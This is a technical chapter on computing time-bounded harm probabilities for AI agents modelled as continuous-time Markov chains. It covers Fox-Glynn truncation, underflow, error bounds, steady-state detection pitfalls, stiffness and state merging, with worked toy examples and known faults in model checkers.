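Uniformization weights each number of ticks k by its Poisson probability, e^(−qt) (qt)ᵏ/k!, but a computer can't always evaluate this formula as written. For the three-state agent over ten hours, qt is 1,000 and e^(−1000) is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive number that the usual 64-bit floating-point format holds with full precision is about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, according to *On the Computation of Poisson Probabilities* (Chagaboina, Carrasco and Suñé). The computer stores positive numbers below about 10⁻³²⁴, including e^(−1000), as zero, which programmers call underflow.

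Suppose a program starts with e^(−qt) as the weight for zero ticks and gets the weight for k ticks by multiplying the previous weight by qt/k. For the three-state agent, this works for horizons up to about seven hours. Beyond about seven and a half hours, the starting weight rounds to zero, which makes all the other weights zero. The program then reports a harm probability of zero, so the agent would pass any harm threshold.

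Working with logarithms avoids underflow but can lose accuracy. For a mean of one million ticks, a common logarithmic formula for the probability of exactly 1,001,000 ticks subtracts one number near 13.8 million from another to get a result near 8. Chagaboina and colleagues measured a loss of about seven of the 16 available digits.

Model checkers usually use the algorithm from *Computing Poisson Probabilities* (Fox and Glynn, 1988). It first determines which numbers of ticks matter, then computes their weights relative to each other, without evaluating e^(−qt).

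### Finding L and R

The truncation points L and R are the smallest and largest numbers of ticks that the sum keeps. Fox and Glynn choose them so that the Poisson probabilities below L and above R are each at most half the truncation tolerance ε. Adding up these tails directly would take time and introduce rounding errors, so they use upper bounds on the tails based on the normal distribution.

Let N be the number of ticks and m the whole-number part of qt. For a width z, the bounds are

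> P(N ≤ ⌊m − z√(qt) − 3/2⌋) ≤ b · e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π))
>
> P(N ≥ ⌈m + z√(2qt) + 3/2⌉) ≤ a · d · e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π))

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. The factors a, b and d correct for the difference between the Poisson and normal distributions:

> a = (1 + 1/qt) · e^(1/16) · √2
>
> b = (1 + 1/qt) · e^(1/(8qt))
>
> d = 1 / (1 − e^(−(2/9)(z√(2qt) + 3/2)))

For qt = 1,000, a is about 1.507, b is about 1.001, and d is practically 1. The program raises z in steps of one until each bound is below ε/2. With ε = 10⁻⁶, both bounds have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁷:

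| Width z | Bound on the left tail | Bound on the right tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

So z = 5 is enough on both sides. L is 1,000 − 158.1 − 1.5, rounded down to 840, and R is 1,000 + 223.6 + 1.5, rounded up to 1,226, so the program needs 387 weights. It still has to compute the harm probabilities for all ticks up to 1,226, because each depends on the one before.

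The right-hand bound is very cautious. The true probability of more than 1,226 ticks is about 2 × 10⁻¹², and a program could stop at 1,159 ticks and still leave out less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the probability on that side. LINE, a program for analysing queues, starts from Fox and Glynn's points and adjusts them with the Chernoff bound, a different tail inequality. For a mean of 1,000 ticks and the same tolerance, this gives L = 835 and R = 1,175.

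For small qt, the right-hand bound holds only for small z. At qt = 400, it holds up to a z just above 7. When qt is below 400, Fox and Glynn therefore use the bound for 400, which is safe because a smaller mean has a lighter right tail. When qt is below 25, they also set L to zero.

### Building the weights from the middle

The most likely number of ticks is m. The program gives it an arbitrary positive weight w(m) and works outwards in both directions:

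> w(i−1) = w(i) · i/(qt)
>
> w(i+1) = w(i) · qt/(i+1)

These are the ratios between neighbouring Poisson probabilities, so each weight is the true probability times the same unknown constant. Dividing each weight by the total W removes the constant.

For the three-state agent, if w(1,000) is 1, then w(999) is also 1 and w(1,001) is 1,000/1,001. The weights fall to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ at the left end of the range, 840 ticks, and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ at the right end, 1,226 ticks. None is close to underflow. The total W is about 79.27, so the probability of exactly 1,000 ticks is 1/79.27, or about 0.0126.

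Fox and Glynn start from a far larger weight, the computer's largest number divided by 10¹⁰(R − L). In 1988 some computers could represent only a much narrower range of numbers, and this choice kept the outermost weights away from zero. They also check for underflow before computing any weights, though they suspect the checks are unnecessary in practice.

The order of addition matters because a computer rounds after every operation. When it adds a tiny number to a large running total, rounding can erase the tiny number. For a very large qt, adding from left to right could lose many small weights on the right that together are not negligible. Fox and Glynn therefore start at both ends and always add the smaller of the next two weights, finishing near m.

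### The 2ε guarantee

Dividing by W makes the kept weights add up to 1, although the true probabilities of those ticks add up to slightly less. The kept weights are therefore too large by at most ε in total, and the omitted probabilities also total at most ε. Fox and Glynn conclude that the error of a weighted sum is at most 2ε times the largest value being weighted.

In a harm calculation, those values are the probabilities of harm within k ticks. The maximum covers every k, including those beyond R, for which the program never computes the probability. Since the three-state agent eventually causes harm with probability 1, the maximum is 1 and the error is guaranteed only to be at most 2ε, however small the probability of harm within ten hours is.

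*Safe On-The-Fly Steady-State Detection for Time-Bounded Reachability* (Katoen and Zapreev, 2006) halves this bound for values that never change sign. Harm probabilities are never negative, so the inflated weights can only raise the result and the missing tails can only lower it. The two errors partly cancel, and the total error is at most ε.

With ε = 10⁻⁶, the agent's computed harm probability of 0.094186 is within 10⁻⁶ of the true value. The actual error is much smaller, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, because ticks just outside the range have harm probabilities similar to those just inside it. An engineer checking a threshold such as 0.1 needs far less accuracy than this.

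### When the threshold is one in a billion

An absolute error of 10⁻⁶ is too large to prove that a harm probability is below 10⁻⁹. Thresholds this small occur in practice, since the strictest level in IEC 61508 allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

Suppose an agent makes calls at random, 100 per hour on average, and the 1,160th call crashes a server. The engineer wants the probability of a crash within ten hours to be at most 10⁻⁹. With q = 100, every tick is one call, so the probability of harm within k ticks is 0 for k ≤ 1,159 and 1 for k ≥ 1,160. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows a program to stop at 1,159 ticks, in which case it returns exactly zero. The true probability is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁷, more than 400 times the engineer's limit.

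Fox and Glynn's R of 1,226 is large enough to include this case only because their right-hand bound is so cautious. If the 1,227th call caused the harm, their sum would also be zero, although the true probability would be about 2 × 10⁻¹².

A smaller ε tightens the error bound and adds little computation, because z grows only with the square root of log(1/ε). For ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the three-state agent needs z = 7, which gives L = 777 and R = 1,315. This adds only 89 ticks, about 7 percent. Fox and Glynn don't specify their algorithm for tolerances below 10⁻¹⁰. At that tolerance, the guaranteed error bound of 2ε is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is a fifth of a threshold of 10⁻⁹ but twice a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰.

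Truncation can't control the relative error in general. *Direct statistical inference for finite Markov jump processes via the matrix exponential* (2018) makes this point about the probability of any single state. The error can be large because, as in the server example, all the harm can come after the last tick that the program computes.

### A lower and an upper bound

Lower and upper bounds can show which side of the threshold the true probability is on, which a single approximate number doesn't. These bounds follow from the fact that the probability of harm within k ticks never falls as k grows.

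Let xₖ be that probability, and let S be the sum of Poisson(k; qt) · xₖ from L to R, with the true Poisson weights rather than the rescaled ones. The omitted terms can't be negative, so S is a lower bound. For the upper bound, every omitted xₖ below L is at most x_L, and every omitted xₖ above R is at most 1. This gives

> S ≤ P(harm by t) ≤ S + x_L · P(N < L) + P(N > R)

The tail bounds from the search for L and R can replace the two exact tail probabilities. For the original three-state agent, x₈₄₀ is about 0.080, so the two limits differ by 0.080 × 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ + 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁷.

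A program can get unscaled weights by starting the recursion from the true probability of m ticks. Methods such as that of Chagaboina and colleagues compute this probability accurately. *Multi-step Uniformization with Steady-State Detection in Nonstationary M/M/s Queuing Systems* (2014) also uses weights that add up to 1 − ε instead of 1.

If a model checker reports only a rescaled result H, an engineer can still bound the true probability from below and above. Rescaling divides S by a number between 1 − ε and 1, so the true probability is at least (1 − ε)H and at most H + ε, apart from rounding. H itself can be above or below the true probability, because rescaling raises the result and omitting the tails lowers it.

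If the upper bound is at most p, the agent meets the requirement. If the lower bound is above p, the agent violates it. If p lies between them, the result is undecided. All three verdicts can occur for the three-state agent if we make harm much rarer and set p to 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. The agent still spends about 1 percent of its time in risky, but the rate from risky to harm is now 20 billionths per hour or less:

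| Rate from risky to harm, per hour | Tolerance ε | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | violated |
| 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | undecided |
| 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | met |

So a coarse tolerance can be enough to reject a dangerous agent but not to approve a safe one. The lower bound is nearly exact even with ε = 10⁻⁶, but the upper bound has to count every run with more than R ticks as if it ended in harm.

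For many models, that allowance is far too large, and a second look at the transition probabilities shrinks it. Let h be the highest probability, over all harmless states, of entering harm at the next tick. An agent that starts outside harm then has a probability of at most k × h of reaching it within k ticks. Adding this up over all the omitted ticks above R gives

> contribution of the right tail ≤ h · qt · P(N ≥ R)

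For the agent in the second row of the table, h is 5 × 10⁻⁹/100, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹. With qt = 1,000 and a tail bound of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, the right tail contributes at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The upper bound falls from 10⁻⁶ to 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the agent meets the threshold with no extra ticks. This doesn't help in the server example, because the last call before the harm leads to it with probability 1, so h is 1.

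### Probabilities too close to call

If the result is undecided, the engineer can lower ε and try again. This eventually leads to a verdict unless the harm probability exactly equals p, in which case the bounds would close in on p forever.

The decidability theorem of Aziz and colleagues guarantees that the search ends if the rates, time limits and thresholds are rational. Either a program can compare the probability with the threshold p exactly, for example when harm is unreachable and its probability is 0, or the two can't be equal, so a close enough approximation shows which is larger.

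The triple-redundant computer from the previous section goes down within three hours with probability 1 − e^(−0.003), or 0.0029955044966 to 13 decimal places. This probability can't equal any rational threshold, but it differs from p = 0.0029955045 by only 3.4 × 10⁻¹². With that threshold, the bounds have to be that close together before the calculation can show that the computer passes. The theorem guarantees that the bounds will eventually be close enough, but it sets no practical limit on how many digits a calculation might need.

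Zhang and colleagues call the original procedure impractical. In *Precisely deciding CSL formulas through approximate model checking for CTMCs*, Feng proves that the approximate algorithm of Baier and colleagues can be the basis of an exact one for formulas that link two conditions with an until, as a harm requirement does. The engineer therefore doesn't need a different algorithm for close cases, though 64-bit arithmetic may not be precise enough for them.

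In practice, a difference of 10⁻¹² from the threshold says little about a real agent, since nobody knows its rates that precisely.

### Faults in real programs

The guarantee is useful only if the program finds L and R correctly. In *Other serious problem in the Fox Glynn implementation*, Elvio Amparore reported to the developers of the model checker MRMC that it computed the wrong left truncation point for means between 25 and 40. With ε = 10⁻⁷, L should have been 0 throughout this range, but MRMC returned 23 for a mean of 25, rising to 38 for a mean of 40.

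The code in Amparore's message shows how this happened. The loop that increased z had an upper limit, and for these means it reached the limit before the tail bound was small enough. The program then kept the initial value z = 0, which puts L just below the mean. Amparore suggested raising the limit and replacing any negative L with zero.

For a mean of 25, the fault discards about 32 percent of the Poisson probability, instead of the permitted 0.000005 percent. The three-state agent has this mean over 15 minutes, and its true probability of harm in that time is 0.00237. The faulty L gives 0.00263 (11 percent too high) if the weights are rescaled and 0.00179 (about 24 percent too low) if they are not. Rescaling also hides the fault, because the remaining weights still add up to 1.

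Amparore's list also shows that the rule for small means can be wasteful. For a mean of one tick, it gave a right truncation point of 173, although 10 would have been enough.

Florian (2014), in *Efficiently Computing Poisson Probabilities for Model Checking Continuous-time Markov Chains*, found another problem in MRMC while building a CTMC checker for Storm. For a model of an embedded control system, MRMC used a highest exit rate of around 90 instead of the true value of about 0.085. The overestimate doesn't make the result wrong, because the uniformization rate q may exceed the highest exit rate, but MRMC performed about a thousand times as many multiplications as PRISM and Storm.

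David Jansen, a co-author of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, published a separate analysis of the 1988 algorithm in 2011. According to ORIS's *Class FoxGlynn*, the developers of that modelling tool used Jansen's analysis to search for L and R, and took only the weights from the original paper. Fox and Glynn's paper includes the factor d in the right-hand bound, as does Florian's version, although a comment in LINE's source code credits Jansen with restoring it. The 1988 paper gives 1.007 as an upper limit for d when qt is at least 25 and z is at least 3, so omitting d would change the bound by less than 1 percent in that range.

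Steady-state detection, a shortcut that stops the calculation once the probabilities seem to have settled, introduces a different error. One common test stops if results some number of ticks apart differ by less than a fraction of ε. Katoen and Zapreev showed that several model checkers stopped too early on a very simple chain and returned wrong verdicts. They saw similar errors on a workstation-cluster model that researchers often use as a benchmark.

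Rare harm is especially likely to trigger this error, because the probabilities change so little from one tick to the next. For the agent that violated the threshold in the table above, the harm probability from normal rises by only 2 × 10⁻¹² per tick. If the program compared results ten ticks apart and stopped when they differed by less than ε/8, with ε = 10⁻⁶, it would stop at the first comparison and report 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ instead of 2.0 × 10⁻⁹. The agent would then pass a threshold of 10⁻⁹, even though its harm probability is twice that.

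A safe test would add up the probability of all runs that haven't reached harm but still could, and let the program stop only when that total is small. In the three-state agent, nearly all runs are still in this group after ten hours.

### Settings in PRISM and Storm

According to PRISM's manual page *Solution methods and options*, an iterative method counts as converged by default when the relative difference between successive iterations, which is the difference divided by the size of the value, falls below 10⁻⁶. This relative test would prevent the early stop in the rare-harm example, since the harm probability still grows by about 0.1 percent per tick after 1,000 ticks. Steady-state detection is on by default, and `-nossdetect` turns it off. The page lists no separate tolerance for the Poisson sum in standard uniformization.

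For large models, PRISM also offers fast adaptive uniformization, which keeps only the states with a non-negligible probability at the current step. By default, its tolerance for omitted steps is 10⁻⁶, and it discards states with a probability below 10⁻¹². For the safer agent in the table, only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of the probability moves into the harm state at each tick, so the method could keep discarding that state. An engineer checking for rare harm should therefore lower both settings.

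According to Storm's documentation, very small values can lead to numerical errors. Users can set a stricter precision with `--precision` (the documentation's example is 10⁻⁶), or switch to exact rational numbers with `--exact` if the model and property support it. Exact arithmetic suits step-bounded formulas, where every probability results from adding and multiplying fractions. It can't represent most time-bounded probabilities, such as 1 − e^(−0.003), because they are irrational.

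### Rounding errors

Rounding is a much smaller problem than truncation if the program only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers. Each operation then adds a relative error of at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The weight at 1,226 ticks is 226 steps from the middle, with two operations per step, so its relative error is at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. A harm probability of 10⁻⁹ calculated this way keeps most of its digits. Fox and Glynn still suggest dividing ε by 10 to allow for rounding in L and R, which makes little difference to the width.

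Subtraction can destroy this accuracy. In PCTL and CSL, "the probability of harm is at most p" is equivalent to "the probability of no harm is at least 1 − p". But 64-bit numbers just below 1 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a program that computes the probability of no harm and subtracts it from 1 can't detect a harm probability of 10⁻¹⁷. Computing the probability of harm directly avoids this problem.

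Even a method with a guaranteed error bound can give the wrong verdict if it ignores rounding. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) demonstrates this on an MDP in which a process repeatedly retries. The model's probabilities look ordinary but lead to very small values during the calculation. PRISM's default method wrongly reported that the property was true, and Storm gave the correct answer, false, only in exact mode.

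That paper's remedy is directed rounding, an option in modern processors that rounds every result up or every result down. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) adds a computer-checked proof that an implementation with directed rounding is correct. The method computes the probability of reaching a state in an MDP without a time limit, approaching the true value from below and above. The code now runs inside the model checker mcsta.

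The same idea would work for the Poisson sum. The program would round everything down for the lower bound S, including the weights and the entries of the uniformized chain, and round everything up for the upper bound. The model's true harm probability would lie between the two results, which account for both truncation and rounding errors.

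## What does the computation cost for a system that acts at machine speed?

Fox-Glynn truncation limits the number of Poisson weights, but it hardly reduces the number of matrix multiplications. An agent that acts 100 times a second takes about 3.15 billion actions in a year, which is also the value of qt if there is one tick per action. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the program needs only about 680,000 weights, because the window between L and R grows with the square root of qt. But it still has to do a matrix multiplication for each of the more than three billion ticks before L.

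The computation takes qt multiplications for each non-zero entry in the matrix. The three-state agent's uniformized chain has five such entries, so a processor that does a billion multiplications per second would finish the calculation for a year of the agent's operation in 16 seconds. For a model with a million states and ten entries per state, the same processor would need a year to do that calculation.

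In 2001, Katoen and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per tick for a queueing model with about 524,000 states on a 440 MHz workstation. At that speed, 3.15 billion ticks would take 150 years. Storing the model in a decision diagram cut the time to 0.81 seconds per tick but didn't change the number of ticks.

Rounding errors also add up over so many ticks. With ten entries per row, the relative error could reach about 4 × 10⁻⁶ in the worst case. This is too small to matter for most thresholds, even very small ones, because the error is relative to the harm probability.

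### The fastest state sets the rate

One fast state makes the clock tick quickly for the whole model, which is a problem when an agent works in milliseconds and its human supervisor in hours. Suppose an agent alternates between planning and acting, and spends a hundredth of a second on each. About once an hour, a human pauses it for a review, which takes an hour on average:

| From | To | Rate per hour |
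|---|---|---|
| planning | acting | 360,000 |
| acting | planning | 360,000 |
| planning or acting | review | 1 |
| review | planning | 1 |
| acting | harm | 0.000004 |

The highest exit rate is about 360,001 per hour, so qt for a year is again 3.15 billion. During an average review the clock ticks 360,000 times, and only one of those ticks changes anything. The harm probability depends almost entirely on the slow rates. The agent acts for about a quarter of the year, so the harm probability is about 1 − e^(−0.00876), or 0.0087.

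Numerical analysts call such models stiff, and even a fairly slow agent can have a stiff model. The coding agents in the TraceLab data average one step every 28 seconds, or about 1.1 million steps in a year of continuous work. But if the model has a separate state for quick tool calls that last a tenth of a second on average, q is at least 10 per second and qt for the year is at least 315 million.

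### Squaring the matrix

Fox and Glynn mention that squaring the matrix repeatedly can skip most of the ticks before L. After 31 squarings, the matrix gives the probabilities for 2.1 billion ticks. A program can combine the right powers to jump straight to L and then take only the 680,000 ticks of the window one at a time.

The drawback is again the growing number of non-zero entries. If the matrix fills up completely, one squaring takes about N³ multiplications for N states. With ten entries per state in the original matrix, the costs for the year compare as follows:

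| States | Multiplications, tick by tick | Multiplications, 31 squarings | Memory for one full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 8 MB |
| 32,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 8 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 8 TB |

For a model with a thousand states, at a billion multiplications per second, squaring and the remaining window together take under a minute, while computing tick by tick takes almost nine hours. Katoen and colleagues' rejection of squaring therefore makes sense for large models, but not for a small model with a very long horizon.

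### Stopping when the probabilities settle

Steady-state detection can save far more ticks than squaring. In tests by Katoen and colleagues, a queueing model with 861 states took 1.01 seconds for a horizon of 10 time units and 1.00 seconds for a horizon of 1,000. The program probably detected that the probabilities had stopped changing and skipped the remaining ticks.

If harm is rare, the probabilities may seem to have settled before they have. The previous section showed this for a test that compares absolute differences, and a test that compares relative differences makes the same error later. Suppose the harm probability grows by the same tiny amount at every tick. After k ticks, one more tick raises it by a fraction of about 1/k. A test that stops when the relative change falls below 10⁻⁶ will therefore stop after about a million ticks, whatever the size of the risk.

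At 100 ticks per second, a million ticks are 2.8 hours. If the agent has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing harm at each tick, its probability of causing harm over the year is about 0.003, but the program would report about 0.000001. This error grows with the horizon.

Katoen and Zapreev observed the same pattern in practice. In their simple test chain, the start state leads to the goal with a probability of about 0.00005, and otherwise to a state that the chain takes a very long time to leave. With an absolute test, PRISM stopped after 2 ticks and another model checker, ETMCC, after 20. With PRISM's default relative test of 10⁻⁶, the premature stop appeared only for horizons of 1,050,000 time units or more. For the workstation cluster, a model with about 5,000 states, it appeared at horizons of 28,000 time units or more.

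Their remedy is the safe test from the previous section, which lets the program stop only when few runs could still reach the goal. In a backward calculation, this test doubles the running time up to the stopping point, because the program must also compute the probability of reaching a state from which the goal is impossible.

The safe test helps when an agent does one task and then shuts down. If a task takes a minute on average and has the same chance of ending at each tick, all but one in four million runs are over after about 91,000 ticks, so the program can stop there even if the horizon is a year. But if the agent works all year, nearly every run that has avoided harm could still end in harm, so the test never succeeds and only doubles the calculation time.

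### A clock that changes speed

*Adaptive uniformization* (Van Moorsel and Sanders, 1994) lets the clock rate vary. After each jump, the program sets the rate to the highest exit rate among the states the chain could then be in.

This works well for the three-state agent. It starts in normal, so the first rate is 1 per hour. After one jump it must be in risky, so the rate is 100. After two jumps it is in normal or harm, and the rate returns to 1. The chain never needs a self-loop outside harm. For ten hours at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, about 60 jumps are enough, while Fox-Glynn truncation needs 1,226 ticks.

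The savings depend on strict alternation between the normal and risky states. The agent with hourly reviews starts in planning, a fast state, so its clock is fast from the first jump. If it starts in review instead, only the first jump is slow. According to *Adaptive Transient Solver*, a documentation page for the modelling tool Möbius, the adaptive rate eventually converges to the standard rate, so the tool starts with the adaptive method and can switch to the standard method later.

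Each jump also takes more computation. In *Transient solution of Markov models by combining adaptive and standard uniformization* (1997), Van Moorsel and Sanders explain that the adaptive method never needs more iterations than the standard one, but that computing the jump probabilities can cancel the gain. When the clock rate varies, the number of jumps no longer has a Poisson distribution, so the Fox-Glynn weights don't apply.

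A related shortcut reduces the number of states instead. In *Time-Bounded Model Checking of Infinite-State Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, Zhang, Hermanns and colleagues build only the part of a model that the chain can reach before the truncation point. They can handle some infinite models this way, but warn that the required depth can become excessive for long time horizons. With three billion ticks, a program would probably have to build every reachable state of a finite model.

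### Merging the fast states

For the agent with hourly reviews, we can remove the fast transitions from the model. Bobbio and Trivedi, in *Aggregation Technique for the Transient Analysis of Stiff Markov Chains*, divide the states into fast and slow ones. If the chain circulates quickly within a group of fast states, the method replaces the whole group with one slow state. If the chain passes quickly through fast states and leaves them, the method replaces those states with a random switch that sends the chain directly to the next slow state.

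Planning and acting form a group of the first kind, so we can merge them into one state called working. The agent spends half its working time acting, so the rate from working to harm is half of 0.000004, or 0.000002 per hour. The merge lowers the highest exit rate to about 1 per hour, and qt for the year falls from 3.15 billion to 8,760. The harm probability changes by only about 10⁻⁸, so it is still 0.0087.

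For the three-state agent, the approximation ignores the time spent in risky. Each time the agent leaves normal, it goes immediately to harm with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns immediately to normal. Ignoring the time in risky raises the probability of harm within ten hours to 1 − e^(−0.1), or 0.0952, about 1 percent above the true 0.0942. With a harm threshold of 0.095, the agent would wrongly fail the check.

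Merging assumes that the fast states settle into their usual proportions before a slow transition occurs. If reviews interrupted the agent as often as it switched between planning and acting, the assumption would fail. Every review sends the agent back to planning, so it would spend only a third of its working time acting, and the merged model would overstate the rate of harm during work by 50%.

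If planning and acting led to harm at the same rate, the merge would be exact, as with the reading and writing states in the earlier example of weak bisimulation. Otherwise, an engineer needs a bound on the error. *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds* (Hu, Taylor and Zhang, 2026) provides one for the probability of reaching a goal within any time limit. The paper calculates the bound from the merged chain's results and some coefficients of the original chain, without solving the original chain, and its results are proved in the proof-checking language Lean.

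The merging rule averages waiting times rather than rates. In the three-state agent, the mean stays in normal and risky are 1 hour and 0.01 hours, so the merged state has an event every 0.505 hours on average. The event leads to harm with probability 0 from normal and 0.01 from risky, or 0.005 on average. This gives a harm rate of 0.0099 per hour and a harm probability of 0.0943 within ten hours, very close to the true value. Averaging the exit rates of 1 and 100 per hour instead would give 50.5 events per hour and a harm probability of 0.92 within ten hours.

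The result is this good partly because the agent visits normal and risky equally often, which matches the equal weights in the rule. However, the merged state assigns both original states the same harm probability. The true ten-hour probability from risky is 0.103, so a runtime monitor that used the merged value would underestimate the danger when the agent was in risky.

Other recent results on fast and slow chains are harder to apply to permanent harm. Hilder, van Meurs and Sharma (2026), in *Non-equilibrium functional inequalities for finite Markov chains*, derive error estimates for merging states, with and without a clear gap between fast and slow rates. But their theory assumes that the chain can get from every state to every other, which is impossible when harm is absorbing. *The Invariant Measure of Multiscale Markov Chains via Fast Arborescence Factorization* (2026) handles more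 than two time scales by repeatedly averaging over the fastest part, but it concerns the long-run distribution, which for the three-state agent is harm with probability 1.

### Solvers that take long steps

A program can also solve the differential equations for the harm probability directly. For the three-state agent, the approximation I + QΔ from the earlier comparison of step and time limits can't take steps longer than 36 seconds. Implicit solvers avoid this limit by choosing new values that satisfy the equations at the end of each step instead of the beginning, but they have to solve a system of linear equations at every step.

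With six-minute steps, ten times the mean stay in risky, the simplest implicit method needs 100 steps to cover ten hours and gives 0.09414 instead of 0.09419. For the agent with hourly reviews, one-hour steps would cover the year in 8,760 steps. But each step can take a lot of computation in a model with a million states, and ordinary solvers estimate their error as they go but don't prove a limit on the total error. The method in *An efficient stiffness-insensitive method for transient analysis of Markov availability models* (Malhotra, 1996) therefore starts with uniformization and switches to a differential-equation solver only if a quick test shows that the model is stiff.

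The 100 implicit steps also give the exact probability of harm by a random time. That time is the sum of 100 exponential waits averaging six minutes each, and it has a mean of ten hours and a standard deviation of one hour. *Efficient Transient Analysis of Markovian Models Using a Block Reduction Approach* builds on this idea of replacing a fixed time limit with a random one.

Krylov methods instead replace a huge matrix exponential with a small one. They multiply a starting list of values by Q a few dozen times and look for the answer among combinations of the resulting lists. *The Arnoldi Aggregation for Approximate Transient Distributions of Markov Chains* (Sonnentag, Michel and Siegle, 2025) uses this approach to shrink a model. A merged state can contain any portion of any original state, so the small model is no longer a Markov chain, and an engineer can't interpret its states as situations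 the agent might be in.

### One day at a time

If a rough answer is enough, the engineer can calculate the risk for one day and use it to bound the risk for a year. The backward method gives the probability of harm within a day from each state. Let d be the highest of these probabilities, excluding the harm state itself. The agent gets through each day without harm with probability at least 1 − d, whatever state it starts the day in, so the probability of harm within the year is at most 1 − (1 − d)³⁶⁵. Using the lowest probability in place of d gives a lower bound.

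For the agent with hourly reviews, the daily harm probability is 0.0000245 if the day starts in planning or acting and 0.0000235 if it starts in review. The probability for the year is therefore between 0.0085 and 0.0089. Computing this range takes 8.6 million ticks instead of 3.15 billion and requires no assumption about fast and slow states. The range would be wider if some states were much more dangerous than others, because the upper bound assumes that every day starts in the most dangerous state.

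### Counting the same year in steps

A step-bounded check takes about as much computation as a time-bounded one if each action counts as a step. An agent that acts 100 times a second without a break takes 3.15 billion steps in a year, and the PCTL algorithm needs one matrix multiplication for each. The time-bounded check has to continue up to R, which adds only about 0.01 percent to the number of multiplications.

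The step-bounded check takes less computation than the time-bounded check when the agent spends much of its time in slow states, because a long stay counts as one step. For the three-state agent, 20 steps of the embedded chain correspond to 1,226 ticks. The agent with hourly reviews works only half the time, so it makes about 1.6 billion moves in a year, half the number of ticks.

Merging planning and acting saves a lot of work in the time-bounded check, but it would change the meaning of a step-bounded formula, because moves between planning and acting count toward k. To get a similar saving, the engineer would have to redefine a step, for example as one period of work between two reviews. The year then contains about 4,380 steps, each with a harm probability of 0.000002, and the result is again 0.0087.

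## What if waiting times are not exponential or the rates are uncertain?

The calculations so far have used exactly known rates and exponential waiting times, which are memoryless. The PRISM lectures write this property as an equation for an exponential wait X:

> Pr(X > t₁ + t₂ | X > t₁) = Pr(X > t₂)

If a wait is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten seconds and nine have passed, the mean remaining wait is still ten seconds. The exponential distribution is the only continuous distribution with this property.

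### Timeouts, tool calls and reviews

Many of an AI agent's waits are not exponential. A ten-second timeout that has run for nine seconds fires one second later. An exponential wait with the same mean has probability 0.095 of ending within the first second and 0.05 of lasting more than 30 seconds.

The longer a slow tool call has run, the longer its expected remaining wait. *SPORK* (2026), a paper on making LLM agents faster, reports a median tool latency of 1.19 seconds on a web-research benchmark and a 95th percentile of 70 seconds. If these latencies were exponential, the 95th percentile would be about 4.3 times the median, or 5 seconds. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) also found tool latencies that span several orders of magnitude. If latencies in the TraceLab data of Zhu and colleagues were exponential with the same mean of 16.8 seconds, calls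 longer than a minute would take up 13 percent of all tool time, but for Claude Code the actual share is 92 percent.

Agents also act in bursts. *CacheWise* (2026) found irregular gaps between requests in recordings of Claude Code, partly because some tools take much longer than others. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls in one hour out of every ten and none in the other nine, an average of 10 per hour. If calls arrived independently at that constant rate, the probability of more than 30 in an hour would be about 8 in 100 million, but for this agent it is one in ten. The inequality that converts a step result into a time result holds for any waiting times, but an engineer who estimated the number of steps from the average rate would get a far too optimistic bound. Giving the model separate working and idle states solves most of this problem, and the model is still a CTMC.

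Human supervisors follow daily routines. *Hierarchical Semi-Markov Models with Duration-Aware Dynamics for Activity Sequences* (2025) shows from time-use data that people usually sleep for about 8 hours and cook for 20 to 30 minutes, and that the time of day affects what they do next.

When reviews happen at fixed intervals, a model that assumes exponential intervals can predict twice the actual risk. Suppose a supervisor reviews an agent every eight hours, and a hidden fault causes harm at a rate of 0.001 per hour until the next review. A fault that starts at a random moment lasts four hours on average, so the probability of harm is about 0.004. With exponential intervals of the same mean length, the fault lasts eight hours on average, and the probability is about 0.008.

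If the intervals between reviews have mean m and standard deviation s, the mean wait from a random moment to the next review is (m/2) × (1 + s²/m²). An exponential distribution has s = m, so its mean wait is m. If reviews are so irregular that s is twice m, the mean wait is 20 hours, and the exponential model underestimates the risk by a factor of about 2.5.

### The right mean, the wrong probability

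In *Observation-Enhanced QoS Analysis of Component-Based Systems*, Paterson and Calinescu (2018) measured how far off an exponential model can be. They built a travel application from six real web services, recorded each service's response times, and set each rate in a CTMC to the inverse of the mean. The model predicted that the application would answer 41.5 percent of requests within one second, but the application answered 16.4 percent. For requests to plan a day trip, the prediction was 36.3 percent and the actual figure was zero.

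The model was wrong because every service had a minimum response time, between 0.045 and 0.71 seconds, while an exponential wait can be arbitrarily short. At two seconds the model instead underestimated the share of finished requests, predicting 79 percent when the true share was above 80 percent.

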